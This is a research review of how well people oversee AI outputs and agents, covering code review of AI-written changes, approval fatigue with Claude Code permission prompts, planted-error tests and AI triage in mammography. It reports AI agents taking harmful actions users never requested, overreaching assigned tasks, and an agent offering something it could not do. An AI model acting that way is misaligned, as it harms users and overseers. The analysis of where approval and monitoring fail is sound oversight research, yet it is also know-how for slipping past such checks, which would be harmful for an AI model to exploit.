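Private work at the leading AI companies may look different. Bodkin and colleagues quote OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam, who wrote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore".

### Fewer reviews but longer conversations

*On Autopilot?* (Gao, Banyongrakkul and colleagues, 2026) found a much larger gap in review coverage in other public projects. It compared code that people wrote alone with code that they submitted under their own names after working with an AI agent. Among merged changes, 79.0% of those written with AI had received no comment or review from another person, compared with 19.8% of those written without it.

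Only 1.3% of the changes that AI agents submitted from their own accounts got no human response. Part of the contrast with agent code that developers submitted themselves may come from how Gao and colleagues counted responses, since they excluded feedback from whoever submitted the change. A developer who reads an agent's code before submitting it therefore isn't counted as responding, but the same developer's comments do count if the agent submits the code from its own account.

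The kind of work probably differs too. Gao and colleagues suspect that people use AI for easy tasks, but did not check. Most of the merged changes written with AI came from people who owned none of the project's existing code, and the average time to merge them was about four hours. Some of these people may have been established contributors using a second username. The study also counts every change equally, so a few busy projects could account for much of the gap.

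Zhong and colleagues found that review conversations about AI-written code were 11.8% longer than those about human-written code, averaging about 1.97 comments instead of 1.76. Their data include only changes that someone commented on, so AI-written code could still get less discussion overall if reviewers comment on fewer of those changes. For example, if reviewers started one conversation on each of 80 out of 100 human-written changes and 60 out of 100 AI-written ones, these averages would give about 141 comments on the human-written changes and 118 on the AI-written ones.

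If reviewers let simple AI-written changes through without comment, the ones they do discuss will also tend to be harder. Some of the additional comments come from the agent. In one 16-turn conversation, an agent offered to submit part of its work separately, and the reviewer later learned that it couldn't. Rahman and colleagues cite a study by Duma and colleagues in which people often steered the agent instead of independently reviewing its code. Conversation length is therefore a poor measure of how closely anyone read the change. The 9% increase in comments at the company that doubled its output is somewhat better evidence of extra human effort, because that count excludes automated comments.

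### Limiting what comes in

An organization that can't keep up may also accept fewer cases. *Reviewing the AI PR Deluge, Late 2026* (Lamb, 2026) describes this happening at Apache DataFusion, an open-source database project whose code Lamb reviews. The project had about 300 changes waiting in the summer of 2026 and 500 by mid-October. The number of accounts submitting their first change each month more than tripled between June and October, and one account submitted 12 changes in under three hours.

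Lamb used to believe that every contributor deserved a careful review, because preparing a change took effort and showed commitment. AI tools weakened that connection. The project responded with new rules and habits:

- Contributors without permission to edit the main code may have only three finished changes waiting at a time.
- The project declines changes from agents that work without meaningful human oversight.
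- Reviewers more readily close changes from very prolific authors who ignore questions or paste in an agent's replies.
- Automatic tests run on the contributors' own computing allowance. Before this change, tests sometimes waited more than seven hours to start.

Most of these measures address the capacity condition by reducing the number of cases that need human review. The limit of three also makes contributors choose which changes matter most, so the project no longer has to do all the sorting. Many reviewers in the survey said they already postpone vague or very large changes, and DataFusion has turned some of that private triage into public rules.

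Lamb also began to question changes that other reviewers had already approved, because some approvals seemed to rest entirely on an AI agent's opinion. In one case, a change shrank from more than 1,200 lines to 191 after repeated requests for a clearer version. The shorter version is much easier to check, but his account doesn't measure whether fewer errors got through. The number of waiting changes was still rising when he wrote in December.

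Strict entry rules can also turn away people who would have become good contributors. Rahman and colleagues describe a study of 294 repositories in which Afroz and colleagues estimated that the merge rate for one-time contributors was about 18% lower than it would otherwise have been. The rules hurt newcomers whether or not they used AI carelessly.

Academic journals can screen submissions more firmly because an editor may reject a paper without sending it to reviewers, which is called a desk rejection. *More Versus Better* (2026), an analysis by the editors of the management journal *Organization Science*, covers the 6,957 initial submissions and 10,389 written reviews that the journal had handled since 2021. *More Versus Better, Part III* reports that submissions had risen by 42% since the release of ChatGPT, mainly because of AI-generated text. The editors used software called Pangram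 to estimate how much of each text AI had written, according to WashU's *Analysis reveals AI’s impact on research, journals*.

Much of the additional work fell on editors, who rejected many of the weakest papers before reviewers saw them. In a passage Carrigan quotes in *Using LLMs to help you write papers*, the editors report that the desk-rejection rate for papers with more than 30% AI text was nearly 30 percentage points higher than for the rest. Only 3.2% of papers with at least 70% AI text reached the stage where the journal invites a revision, while the share for papers with little AI text was over three times as high.

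The editors believe they usually rejected these papers for low quality, without recognizing the writing as AI-generated. That would be a sensible way to save reviewers' time, but a well-written paper with a faulty analysis could pass the first screening as easily as before.

Some reviewers had also started using AI, and more than 30% of reviews showed signs of it. According to Organization Science, these reviews focused more narrowly on theory and paid less attention to data and methods. Editors relied instead on the human-written reviews and their own judgment. A count of completed reviews would not have shown this loss of depth. However, these figures depend on the detection software, and authors who use AI heavily may differ from other authors in many ways.

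The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence kept up its coverage by recruiting more reviewers. *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?* (Verma, 2026) reports that the association received nearly 29,000 papers for its 2026 meeting, about twice as many as the year before, and tripled its program committee to 28,000 people. Every paper that met the submission rules got at least two human reviews and one AI review. About one in seven of the committee members and chairs who answered a survey said the AI reviews had changed their evaluation of a paper. The survey asked for opinions and did not establish whether the larger committee caught more mistakes.

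### Errors that leave no record

A reviewer who catches an error usually leaves a comment, a correction or a rejection, but a missed error leaves only an ordinary approval in the log, just as a sound change does. The error enters the record only if someone discovers it later, and even then a researcher has to link it to the right change and find out whether anyone had reviewed that change.

Older research gives some reason to worry about lost coverage. Bodkin and colleagues cite a 2014 study by McIntosh and colleagues, in which participation in code review predicted how many defects appeared after release. That study predates AI coding agents, and it counted only defects that someone noticed.

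The records show even less about which errors reviewers miss, so they can't show whether people neglect scattered errors because they are focusing on one conspicuous type. If a reviewer commented on one file and not on another, they may still have read the second file carefully and found nothing to say.

An organization could find out which errors escaped by having experts re-examine a random sample of released cases, including those that nobody reviewed the first time. This takes a lot of work when errors are rare. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 1% to 2% in the share of cases with escaped errors, at the usual 5% significance level, the experts would have to re-examine about 2,300 cases from before the rise and 2,300 from after it. At ten minutes each, that is more than 750 hours, assuming the experts miss nothing.

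## How closely do people check AI agents that ask for approval?

An AI agent that pauses for permission often interrupts other work, and most of its requests are harmless. Much of the evidence on how people respond comes from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Anthropic says users spend an average of 20 hours a week with the tool. Until August 2026, they had to approve each command or file change by default.

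### Approval rates in Claude Code

Users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic's earlier post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, gives 93% and warns of approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. But users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents before it starts work, so they don't approve everything by reflex. They may, however, reject a plan because they want something different rather than because they found a mistake.

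Many users avoid approval prompts. In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without approval, and nearly all of these users had rules broad enough to permit almost any command. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that bypasses permission checks.

Anthropic published the 97% figure about its own product and gave no sample size. The figure appeared in a post explaining why the company was replacing most prompts with an automated check.

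### Why a high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness

Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests and 10 of them are harmful. Two users can approve the same share with very different results.

| User | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads each request | 9 of 10 | 21 of 990 | 97% |
| Refuses 3% at random | 0.3 of 10 on average | 29.7 of 990 on average | 97% |

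A high approval rate alone is evidence of poor checking only if many of the requests deserved refusal. If 10 of 1,000 requests were harmful, a perfect reviewer would approve 99%. If 100 were harmful, a user who approved 97% refused only 30 requests, and so must have let at least 70 harmful ones through.

### Do experienced users stop paying attention?

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions let all actions run without manual approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share exceeds 40%. These figures cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025.

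More experienced users also interrupt Claude more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for users with around 10 sessions. A turn runs from when Claude starts working until it stops, and half of turns last less than about 45 seconds. Anthropic concludes that people move from approving each action to watching the agent and stepping in when necessary. The Decoder, a technology news site, took a less favorable view and wrote in a headline that experienced users "don't intervene much more often".

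The rise in interruptions is weak evidence of closer watching. A user who approves each action can stop a bad one by refusing it, but a user who has turned on automatic approval has to interrupt. Interruptions would rise as people switched to automatic approval, even if they paid the same attention. Experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, which need more human input, and people who reach 750 sessions may differ from those who give up earlier.

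Users interrupt agents for many reasons other than catching mistakes. Claude classified the reasons for 500,000 interruptions and found that in 32%, the user supplied missing technical context or a correction. In 17%, Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in another 7%, the user had already received enough help.

Interviews suggest that people sometimes watch agents closely and sometimes stop paying attention. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) reports interviews with 17 experienced developers, who set limits beforehand, planned work with the agent, monitored it live and reviewed the results afterward. Approval records would miss most of this work. But some developers also treated passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 12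 regular AI users. One described checking at first and becoming "mindless" once the system seemed to do a good job. Another watched YouTube while a coding agent worked.

To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to know which actions deserved an interruption. Suppose two experienced users each see 1,000 turns, 20 of which contain a serious mistake, and each interrupts 90 times. With the same interruption rate, one user could stop 15 of the mistakes while the other stops two and interrupts mainly because the agent is slow. A good test would give new and experienced users the same tasks, plant the same mistakes in the agent's work, and record how many mistakes each group stopped before they did damage.

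The timing of checks matters because errors often begin well before anything looks wrong. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), Wang, Wen and colleagues traced 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. The error typically entered about 18% of the way through a run and became visible much later. In 72% of the runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the failure. An attentive person might have noticed that evidence, but one who waited for obvious trouble would often have stepped in too late. However, a language model did the tracing, and the study did not test human supervisors.

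### One dangerous command among routine ones

Anthropic ran an experiment with planted errors, although it compared early and late points in a session instead of new and experienced users. A research vendor hired 1,053 testers for the coding sessions. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Anthropic's automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

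Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Older monitoring experiments found a similar decline, called the vigilance decrement. In ordinary use, Claude Code users refuse 3% of all prompts. That is close to the testers' 5%, so late in a session the testers may barely have distinguished dangerous commands from harmless ones. The comparison is rough because the groups differ and Anthropic doesn't report how often the testers refused harmless commands.

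Fatigue may not explain the whole decline. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late figures come from different people. Those who reached 50 prompts may have clicked through them faster from the start. Assigning the command's position at random would reduce this problem, but the post doesn't say whether the vendor did this. The testers also had none of their own files at stake.

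Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Of the sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated check. Harmful actions therefore get past human approval. But the approval method may not have caused the difference, because the two groups of users may have been doing different work.

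### Checking without finding the defect

Dissanayake and colleagues studied errors that took more work to find than the dangerous commands in Anthropic's test, which were plain to see. They asked 36 people to each complete six short Python tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two of the tasks, and in two others it had a defect that made the supplied checks fail. In the remaining two, it had a silent defect, which passed those checks but broke one of the task's requirements. The instructions warned participants that the checks covered only basic functionality.

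Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects for which the researchers had results. They usually did something beyond the required check, as they did in 65 tasks, but many of these efforts did not expose the defect.

| How far the participant got | Tasks with a silent defect |
|---|---|
| Started the task | 71 |
| Checked something related to the task's specific requirements | 40 |
| Produced evidence that could reveal the defect | 35 |
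| Recognized the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed the other two defects without going through all these stages. In 23 tasks, they made only generic checks, such as rerunning the supplied example or telling the agent to check its own code.

In one task, the agent's code kept a running total of a customer's charges but ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example or testing a cancelled charge might not have revealed the error. A participant who entered a charge and an equal refund would have seen a balance other than zero, but choosing that test required thinking about what could go wrong with refunds.

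Participants' confidence did not predict whether they would succeed. They rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 tasks where they failed to fix the defect. Time spent was a better predictor, averaging 10.8 minutes on successful tasks and 5.8 on unsuccessful ones. Successful participants also spent a larger share of their time without typing, perhaps because they were reading or thinking. A careful reviewer could therefore look inactive in a log of clicks and messages.

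Participants with more Python skill fixed more of the silent defects. Beginners fixed 17%, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. Experience with AI agents made no clear difference, but with only 36 participants, the study can't rule out a modest effect in either direction.

People improved after seeing how their first three solutions had done. They fixed 28% of silent defects in the first round and 51% in the second. They did extra checks about equally often in both rounds but recognized the defect more often in the second. The improvement may come from the feedback, practice or both.

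A visible failure may also have made participants briefly more careful. They fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a task with failing checks, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. Only six participants contributed to the second figure. Across the whole study, participants did about equally well before and after a visible failure. The share of silent defects fixed also varied by task, from 8% to 75%.

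### When the prompt leaves out the problem

A reviewer can read a request carefully and still lack the information to judge it. Suppose a user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals, and the agent asks to send the auditor a file called report.csv. The recipient is allowed and the file name looks ordinary, but the request doesn't show that the agent has copied the full invoices into the file.

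*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tested requests of this kind on 80 unpaid volunteers. Each person saw one of four screens and made 12 decisions, half of them about requests that broke the user's instructions.

| Information on the screen | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
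| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| Details, original instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, organized around the action's consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

People given more information mainly got better at telling unsafe requests from safe ones, though they also became somewhat more inclined to refuse. Sensitivity, calculated with the signal detection formula used earlier for rare targets, rose from about 1.3 with the short description to 1.8 with the most organized screen. It is uncertain whether organizing the facts helps more than just providing them. After adjustment, organizing them cut unsafe approvals by an estimated 7.9 percentage points, but the 95% interval ran from a 19.7-point drop to a 3.8-point rise.

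Uninformative prompts also cause problems in real use. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyzes 290 reports about agents and users' files, and identifies user review as a contributing factor in 105. Users had let actions through automatically in 80 cases, and prompts gave them too little information in 31. For instance, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it allows any code in the script to run. These reports can't show how often such problems occur among all agent actions.

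People outside software also catch some inappropriate requests. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 participants supervise an agent through a simulated day of email, travel and shopping. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond the assigned task. The 34 participants who decided on every action blocked those seven 60% of the time and allowed the necessary ones 94% of the time.

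Fewer prompts did not make people stricter. In a second group, an AI model approved eight necessary actions and left ten for the participant, including all seven excessive ones. Participants blocked 54% of the excessive actions. A third group first wrote rules to allow, forbid or ask about four types of action, such as spending money. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, then approved 67% of the excessive actions they were asked about, compared with 40% among participants who decided on every action. This comparison is less reliable because Yan added people to the third group after random assignment had ended.

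Participants who approved an excessive action weren't always being careless. Among those who decided on every action, 88% let the agent call the airport to confirm a flight, but only 21% let it post publicly that they were traveling. Some may have wanted the call even though nobody had assigned it.

These two experiments probably overstate how reliable approval is in practice. Inappropriate requests made up 39% of the actions in Yan's experiment and half of those in Hossain's, but they are much rarer in ordinary use, and people tend to miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. Anthropic's testers, who faced a single dangerous command among routine ones, missed it 86% of the time.

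### Drug-safety alerts in hospitals

Doctors have dealt with frequent warnings that seldom require a change for much longer. Prescribing software warns them about allergies, drug interactions and unusual doses, and they can usually override the alerts. Across 23 studies in the systematic review *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, doctors overrode 46% to 96% of alerts. Expert reviewers judged 29% to 100% of the overrides appropriate.

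That range makes the override rate hard to interpret. If doctors override 950 of 1,000 alerts and 95% of those overrides are appropriate, they wrongly dismiss about 48 alerts. If only 30% are appropriate, they wrongly dismiss 665.

The reasons doctors give for overriding drug alerts don't show how closely they checked them. *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari, 2023) found that doctors at one Saudi hospital overrode 92% of 7,098 interaction alerts. The most common reason, at 33%, was that they would monitor the patient as recommended. This may have been a considered decision, or it may have been the easiest answer to select. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* found that doctors at two other Saudi hospitals overrode 95% of 4.4 million alerts and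 gave no reason for 38%. Among the alerts that experts examined there, doctors most often went wrong by overriding drug allergy warnings, which can be dangerous.

A reviewer's acceptance of an alert can also be misleading. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians’ Responses* describes many doctors who dropped an order after an alert and later placed it again. The researchers counted an identical order within 48 hours as an override.

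*Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) examined what predicts whether clinicians override alerts and reminders. The study covered 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York City, with about 326,000 drug alerts and 1.27 million reminders about recommended care, such as vaccinations. The results are clearer for reminders, because clinicians accepted fewer than 1% of the drug alerts, which left little room to detect differences.

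Clinicians' acceptance rate was 30% lower for each additional reminder per visit, so a clinician who accepted 20% of reminders at three per visit would be expected to accept about 14% at four. The rate was also 10% lower for every 5-percentage-point increase in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient that year. Clinicians who saw more patients did not accept fewer reminders.

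Repetition can lead clinicians to override reminders without making them less attentive. A doctor who has already considered a reminder and decided against it has little reason to reconsider. Ancker and colleagues found that after clinicians overrode a reminder once, they overrode 88% of its repeats, compared with 52% when they had accepted it the first time. The study did not assess whether individual overrides were appropriate, and its comparison between clinicians can't prove that repetition caused the overrides.

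They also tested whether clinicians became less responsive to new reminders over time. Acceptance fell after an early peak for only one of the six reminders they followed, which was for flu vaccination, probably because more patients had already been vaccinated elsewhere. However, in a study by Embi and Leonard, the response rate to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks.

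The evidence on volume is also mixed. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* describes a British study in which nurses who received more than 20 alerts per shift overrode more of them and reported being less vigilant than nurses who received fewer than 10. However, these nurses may have had harder shifts in other ways. Timing can also matter. In *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, clinicians described quickly dismissing alerts that appeared when they opened a patient's chart for another purpose.

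If people respond to agent prompts as they did to the reminders in New York, repeated requests to approve the same harmless command may reduce checking more than a long working day does. The agent experiments can't confirm this because none varied repetition separately from the number of prompts.

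## Which methods of directing attention catch more errors?

Any method that steers reviewers toward some cases can leave them with less time for the others, or make them less suspicious of them. A fair test therefore counts every missed error, including those in the cases that got less scrutiny. Few studies have done this. The best evidence comes from breast cancer screening, where researchers tracked the cancers found after a screening result had been clear.

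### A second reader for risky mammograms

In European screening programs, two radiologists usually read every mammogram. A Swedish trial called MASAI tested whether AI could identify which mammograms need a second reader. The trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or to the usual double reading (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025, *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*).

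In the AI group, the Transpara software scored each examination from 1 to 10 for cancer risk. One radiologist read the examinations that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10, about 7% of the total. Radiologists could see the score from the start. For scores of 8 and above, the software also marked suspicious areas, but radiologists were told to read the images first and turn on the marks at the end.

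In *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026) later counted the trial's interval cancers, which are cancers diagnosed between a clear screening result and the next screening. These are the trial's nearest equivalent to escaped errors, although some grow so fast that no reader could have seen them at the screening.

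| Result | AI-supported screening | Double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women called back who had no cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |

Radiologists in the AI group found 29% more cancers with 44% fewer readings, and raised almost the same number of false alarms. They found about 5.5 cancers per 1,000 readings, compared with 2.4 in the other group.

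The effect on escaped errors is less certain. The rate of interval cancers was 12% lower in the AI group, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% lower to 18% higher. Gommers and colleagues ruled out an increase of 20% or more, as planned, but did not establish a reduction. The headline of Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*, which refers to fewer missed cancers, therefore overstates the result.

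The rates imply about 82 interval cancers in the AI group and 93 in the other. Screening found 76 more cancers in the AI group, but only 11 fewer appeared afterward. Chance may explain part of that gap, but many of the additional cancers probably would not have surfaced before the next screening, and some might never have caused harm. They still raise sensitivity, which is the number of cancers found at screening divided by the total of those and the interval cancers. The AI group had no increase in the lowest-grade early cancers, which is evidence against harmless findings explaining the whole gain.

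The trial also can't show which part of the intervention worked. Radiologists in the AI group had the scores, the marks, a second reader for the riskiest images and an instruction to call back women in roughly the top 1% unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. The researchers wanted the scores to make readers more suspicious of high-risk images and less suspicious of low-risk ones. This uses the low-prevalence effect, but it could also increase misses among the low-risk images. Kristina Lång, the principal investigator, says in AuntMinnieEurope's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, cuts workload* that her team is checking this by running the same software on the other group's images and comparing how radiologists perform at each level of risk.

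### Why the result may not transfer

In MASAI, the researchers removed most second readings, but a radiologist still read every examination. An organization with too many AI outputs usually wants to skip the first reading too.

*AI performance by mammographic density in a retrospective cohort study* covers 99,489 women screened in Norway. Its data suggest that if radiologists had skipped everyone with an AI score of 1 to 5, they would have read 55% fewer examinations and missed 15 of the 688 cancers that screening found. That is about one such cancer per 3,700 skipped examinations, compared with one per 66 among the rest. These figures were calculated from past data rather than measured in a trial, and they leave out interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings.

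A score that good leaves only 2% of the known cancers in the skipped pile, while the filter in the running example leaves 77% of the errors in the unflagged pile. An office can find out how its own filter compares only by testing it on cases whose true status it knows. Screening programs have such cases because biopsies and cancer registries eventually reveal who had cancer, but few offices have a comparable record of which letters were wrong.

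The measurement also goes out of date, because AI drafting tools change every few months, whereas the trial used one version of its software throughout. Even in MASAI, only 7% of examinations received the top score, although the developers had calibrated the software to give it to about a tenth.

The readers were also unusual. Fourteen of the 16 radiologists had more than five years of experience in screening, and they were looking for a single disease. They were willing to overrule the software, and called back only 39% of the women it rated most at risk. The gain in detection was 20% among the first 80,000 women and 29% in the full trial, and Hernström and colleagues suggest that radiologists may have needed time to get used to the AI. A reviewer who is new to the tool and checks a letter for every possible mistake may gain less from a risk score.

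### Random checks beside targeted ones

To know whether targeting is safe, an office needs the error rate of the outputs it neglects, which it can estimate by checking a random sample of them. Suppose a reviewer in the running example draws 100 of the 990 unflagged outputs at random and checks them perfectly. The chance of finding at least one error is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. On average, though, the reviewer catches only one of the 9.9 errors, and the other 8.9 go out uncorrected.

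Random checks prevent many more errors when the errors share a cause. If one outdated table produced all 9.9 errors, the same 100 checks would have a 63% chance of exposing it. The office would prevent about 6.3 errors on average, instead of one, if it corrected every affected letter whenever the checks exposed the table.

For scattered errors, the value lies in the measurement. If the true error rate is q, the chance that n random outputs are all sound is (1 − q)^n. This falls to 5% when n is about ln 20/q, which gives a simple rule:

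clean checks needed ≈ 3/q.

To claim with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of its unflagged outputs are wrong, an office needs to check about 300 of them at random and find no errors. For a claim of 0.1%, it needs about 3,000 checks. If the checks turn up one error, the 1% claim requires about 470 checks, and with two errors it requires about 630. If reviewers catch only 60% of the errors they see, the office also needs to divide the required number of checks by 0.6, so 300 error-free checks become 500.

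Estimates from small samples are rough. Three errors in 300 checks give an estimated error rate of 1%, but the 95% interval runs from about 0.2% to 2.9%, or from 2 to 29 errors a day in the unflagged pile. A sudden jump in the error rate is easier to notice. With 20 random checks a day, the daily chance of finding at least one error is 18% when the error rate is 1% and 88% when it is 10%.

An office can gain this knowledge without missing many more errors. The office with 100 minutes a day catches the most errors by spending all that time on the 10 flagged outputs. If it moves 10 of those minutes to two random unflagged outputs, it catches about 0.08 fewer errors a day under the earlier detection curve, or one fewer every 13 working days. After a year of 250 working days, it has made 500 random checks, each with a 63% chance of catching an error if there is one. If those checks find no errors,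 the office can claim an error rate below 1% for the unflagged outputs, provided the drafting tool hasn't changed during the year.

A computer should draw the sample. Reviewers who choose cases themselves are likely to pick the ones that stand out, which defeats the purpose.

### Learning where to look

An organization with dozens of kinds of AI output has to decide how many times to check each kind without knowing how reliable the AI is on it. Ye and Lyu's method estimates that reliability while the organization spends its checking budget. In their setting, a firm wants to know the average human answer to each of many questions. An AI model predicts the answers almost for free, while every human answer costs money.

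The *difficulty* A of a question is the variance that remains in the human answers after the firm has made the best use of the AI's predictions. With n human answers, the expected squared error of the estimated average is A/n. If the firm knew every A, it should buy answers in proportion to

√(wA/c),

where w is the importance of the question and c the cost of one answer. A question that is four times as difficult as another should get twice as many answers. Since the firm doesn't know A, it proceeds in steps:

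1. Buy three human answers to every question.
2. For each question, compare the human answers with the AI's predictions and estimate the difficulty that remains.
3. Add a margin for uncertainty, which shrinks as the number of answers grows.
4. Buy the next answer for the question with the highest value of w(A + margin)/(cn²), which approximates how much one more answer would reduce the error per unit of cost.
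5. Update the estimates and repeat from step 3 until the money runs out.

The margin protects against learning traps. Without it, a question whose first few answers happened to agree would look easy, and the firm might never buy enough answers to discover its mistake. The firm never drops a question permanently, because an easy one becomes attractive again as the others accumulate answers.

In simulations with 100 questions, the method matched the accuracy of an equal split with 18% to 23% fewer human answers. The gain was much smaller on real data from a survey of more than 2,000 people, where the method needed at most 4.5% fewer answers. With fewer than about 1,650 answers in total, or 24 per question, the equal split was more accurate. The main cause was a milder form of the trap. When the early answers to a yes-or-no question mostly agreed, the method collected too few further answers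 while its estimate was still wrong. The method gained most when the questions differed widely in difficulty, importance and cost. In scenarios that Ye and Lyu designed with such differences, its error was up to 40% lower.

These results are about estimating averages accurately, not catching errors, and the two goals can require opposite choices. Suppose the office in the running example wants the best estimate of its total number of errors. By the same square-root rule, each pile's share of the checks should be proportional to its size times √(q(1 − q)), which is 10 × 0.46 = 4.6 for the flagged pile and 990 × 0.0995 = 98.5 for the unflagged one. The unflagged pile should therefore get about 96% of the checks. If the office instead wants to catch errors and has 100 minutes a day, the unflagged pile should get none. An office with both goals should set aside separate time for each and judge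 each by its own results.

### Warnings and attention signals

An organization can show people every case and signal where to be careful, instead of choosing which cases they see. Ye and Lyu point to two studies of such signals. One of them, *Warnings and endorsements* (DiSorbo, Ferreira and colleagues, 2025), examines predictions that an AI makes well in ordinary cases and badly in unusual ones. People tend to adjust the AI's prediction by similar amounts in both, although they should adjust it more in unusual cases. The researchers put warnings on unusual cases and endorsements on ordinary ones to help people tell them apart.

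The endorsement matters as much as the warning, because people use it to decide which cases to leave alone. This helps when the AI is better than people on ordinary cases and they have been wrongly overriding its good predictions. But a scattered error can occur in an ordinary letter, and an endorsement would make a reviewer less likely to look for it.

Poulidis, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Action vs. attention signals for human-AI collaboration*, compared two kinds of signals given to chess players. Action signals recommended a move, while attention signals indicated only that the position was critical. Both improved play. Action signals helped more, but only in the positions where they appeared, and they sometimes led to positions that players didn't know how to handle. Attention signals also improved players' moves in positions without any signal.

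The chess result is the opposite of what happened in the image searches, where marks drew people's eyes away from unmarked targets. The tasks may explain the difference. A chess player has to think of a move in every position, with or without a signal, and a good move at a critical moment can make the next few easier. A reviewer can approve an unflagged letter without reading it, and care over one letter doesn't improve the next. The chess result shows that a signal need not harm the unflagged cases, but reviewers can neglect those cases more easily than chess players can. Neither study counted the errors reviewers missed in a review queue.

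### Planted errors and feedback

Many airports use software that inserts pictures of weapons into x-ray images of real bags and then tells screeners whether they found them. This practice, called threat image projection, shows screeners weapons more often and records how often each screener misses the inserted ones. It can't show how many real weapons screeners miss, because nobody knows how many passengers carried one.

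Laboratory evidence suggests that planting errors can work. In 2007, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had people search simulated baggage for rare targets without feedback. They interrupted the search with short bursts in which targets were common and people were told after each answer whether they were right. The bursts led people to miss fewer of the rare targets afterward, mainly because they became more willing to report one. People also raised more false alarms, so an office that plants errors should expect more queries about correct letters.

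The bursts combined feedback with frequent targets. In the dot and blood-cell experiments, feedback given while targets were rare instead made people less willing to report one, so they missed more. Telling reviewers of a very reliable tool how each decision turned out could therefore make them miss a larger share of its errors.

Planting only a few errors may not be enough to keep people alert. Radiologists in the study by Evans and colleagues still missed many of the cancers that researchers had added to their normal work. Reading time limits how many errors an office can plant. If a reviewer reads 100 unflagged letters a day and one of them has a real error on average, adding five letters with planted errors would raise the share with an error from 1% to 5.7% and increase the reading by 5%.

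Planted errors are a more dependable measurement than random checks because they reveal what reviewers miss, which random checks can't. If reviewers find 3 errors in 300 random outputs but catch only 60 of 100 planted errors, the true error rate is probably closer to 3/(300 × 0.6), or 1.7%, than to 1%. Anthropic ran a test of this kind by placing a single dangerous command among routine requests, and it revealed a problem that approval rates alone could not.

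A correction based on planted errors is accurate only if they are as hard to find as the real ones. This is easiest to achieve for a known fault, such as a dose taken from an outdated table. Scattered errors are difficult to imitate because nobody has a list of them. Reviewers may also learn to recognize planted errors, and the office must remove every one before a letter goes out.

### AI as a first reader

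A second AI system can read every output and pass only the doubtful ones to a person. Suppose it reads the 990 unflagged outputs, 1% of which contain an error, and flags 60% of those with errors and 5% of the sound ones. A person then has 55 outputs to read instead of 990, and 11% of them contain an error. About four errors remain among the other 935.

Breast screening again provides the best evidence, though most of it comes from reanalysing past cases as if AI had replaced one of the two human readers. *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* found that this halved the number of human readings but led to 53% more cases needing a further decision. If each of these decisions takes five times as long as a normal reading, the total time still fell by about 40%. Roy, Sossavi and Molière, in *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, warn that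 replacing the second reader may mainly move work to the people who settle disagreements.

People and AI also miss different cancers. In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, one person and an AI together found more cancers than two people did, but missed 40 that the two people caught. Changing the reviewers can therefore reduce total misses and still let through some errors that the previous reviewers would have caught.

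These results come from a favorable setting, because the AI that read the images had not produced them. A model that checks its own text, or text from a model with similar training, may make the same mistakes again. If the checker and the model that wrote the text both misread the name of an unusual drug, the checker will not flag the error. If they share 3 of the 9.9 errors in the unflagged pile, running the checker again may catch some of the other 6.9, but it will miss those 3 every time, and so will a person who reads only what it flags.

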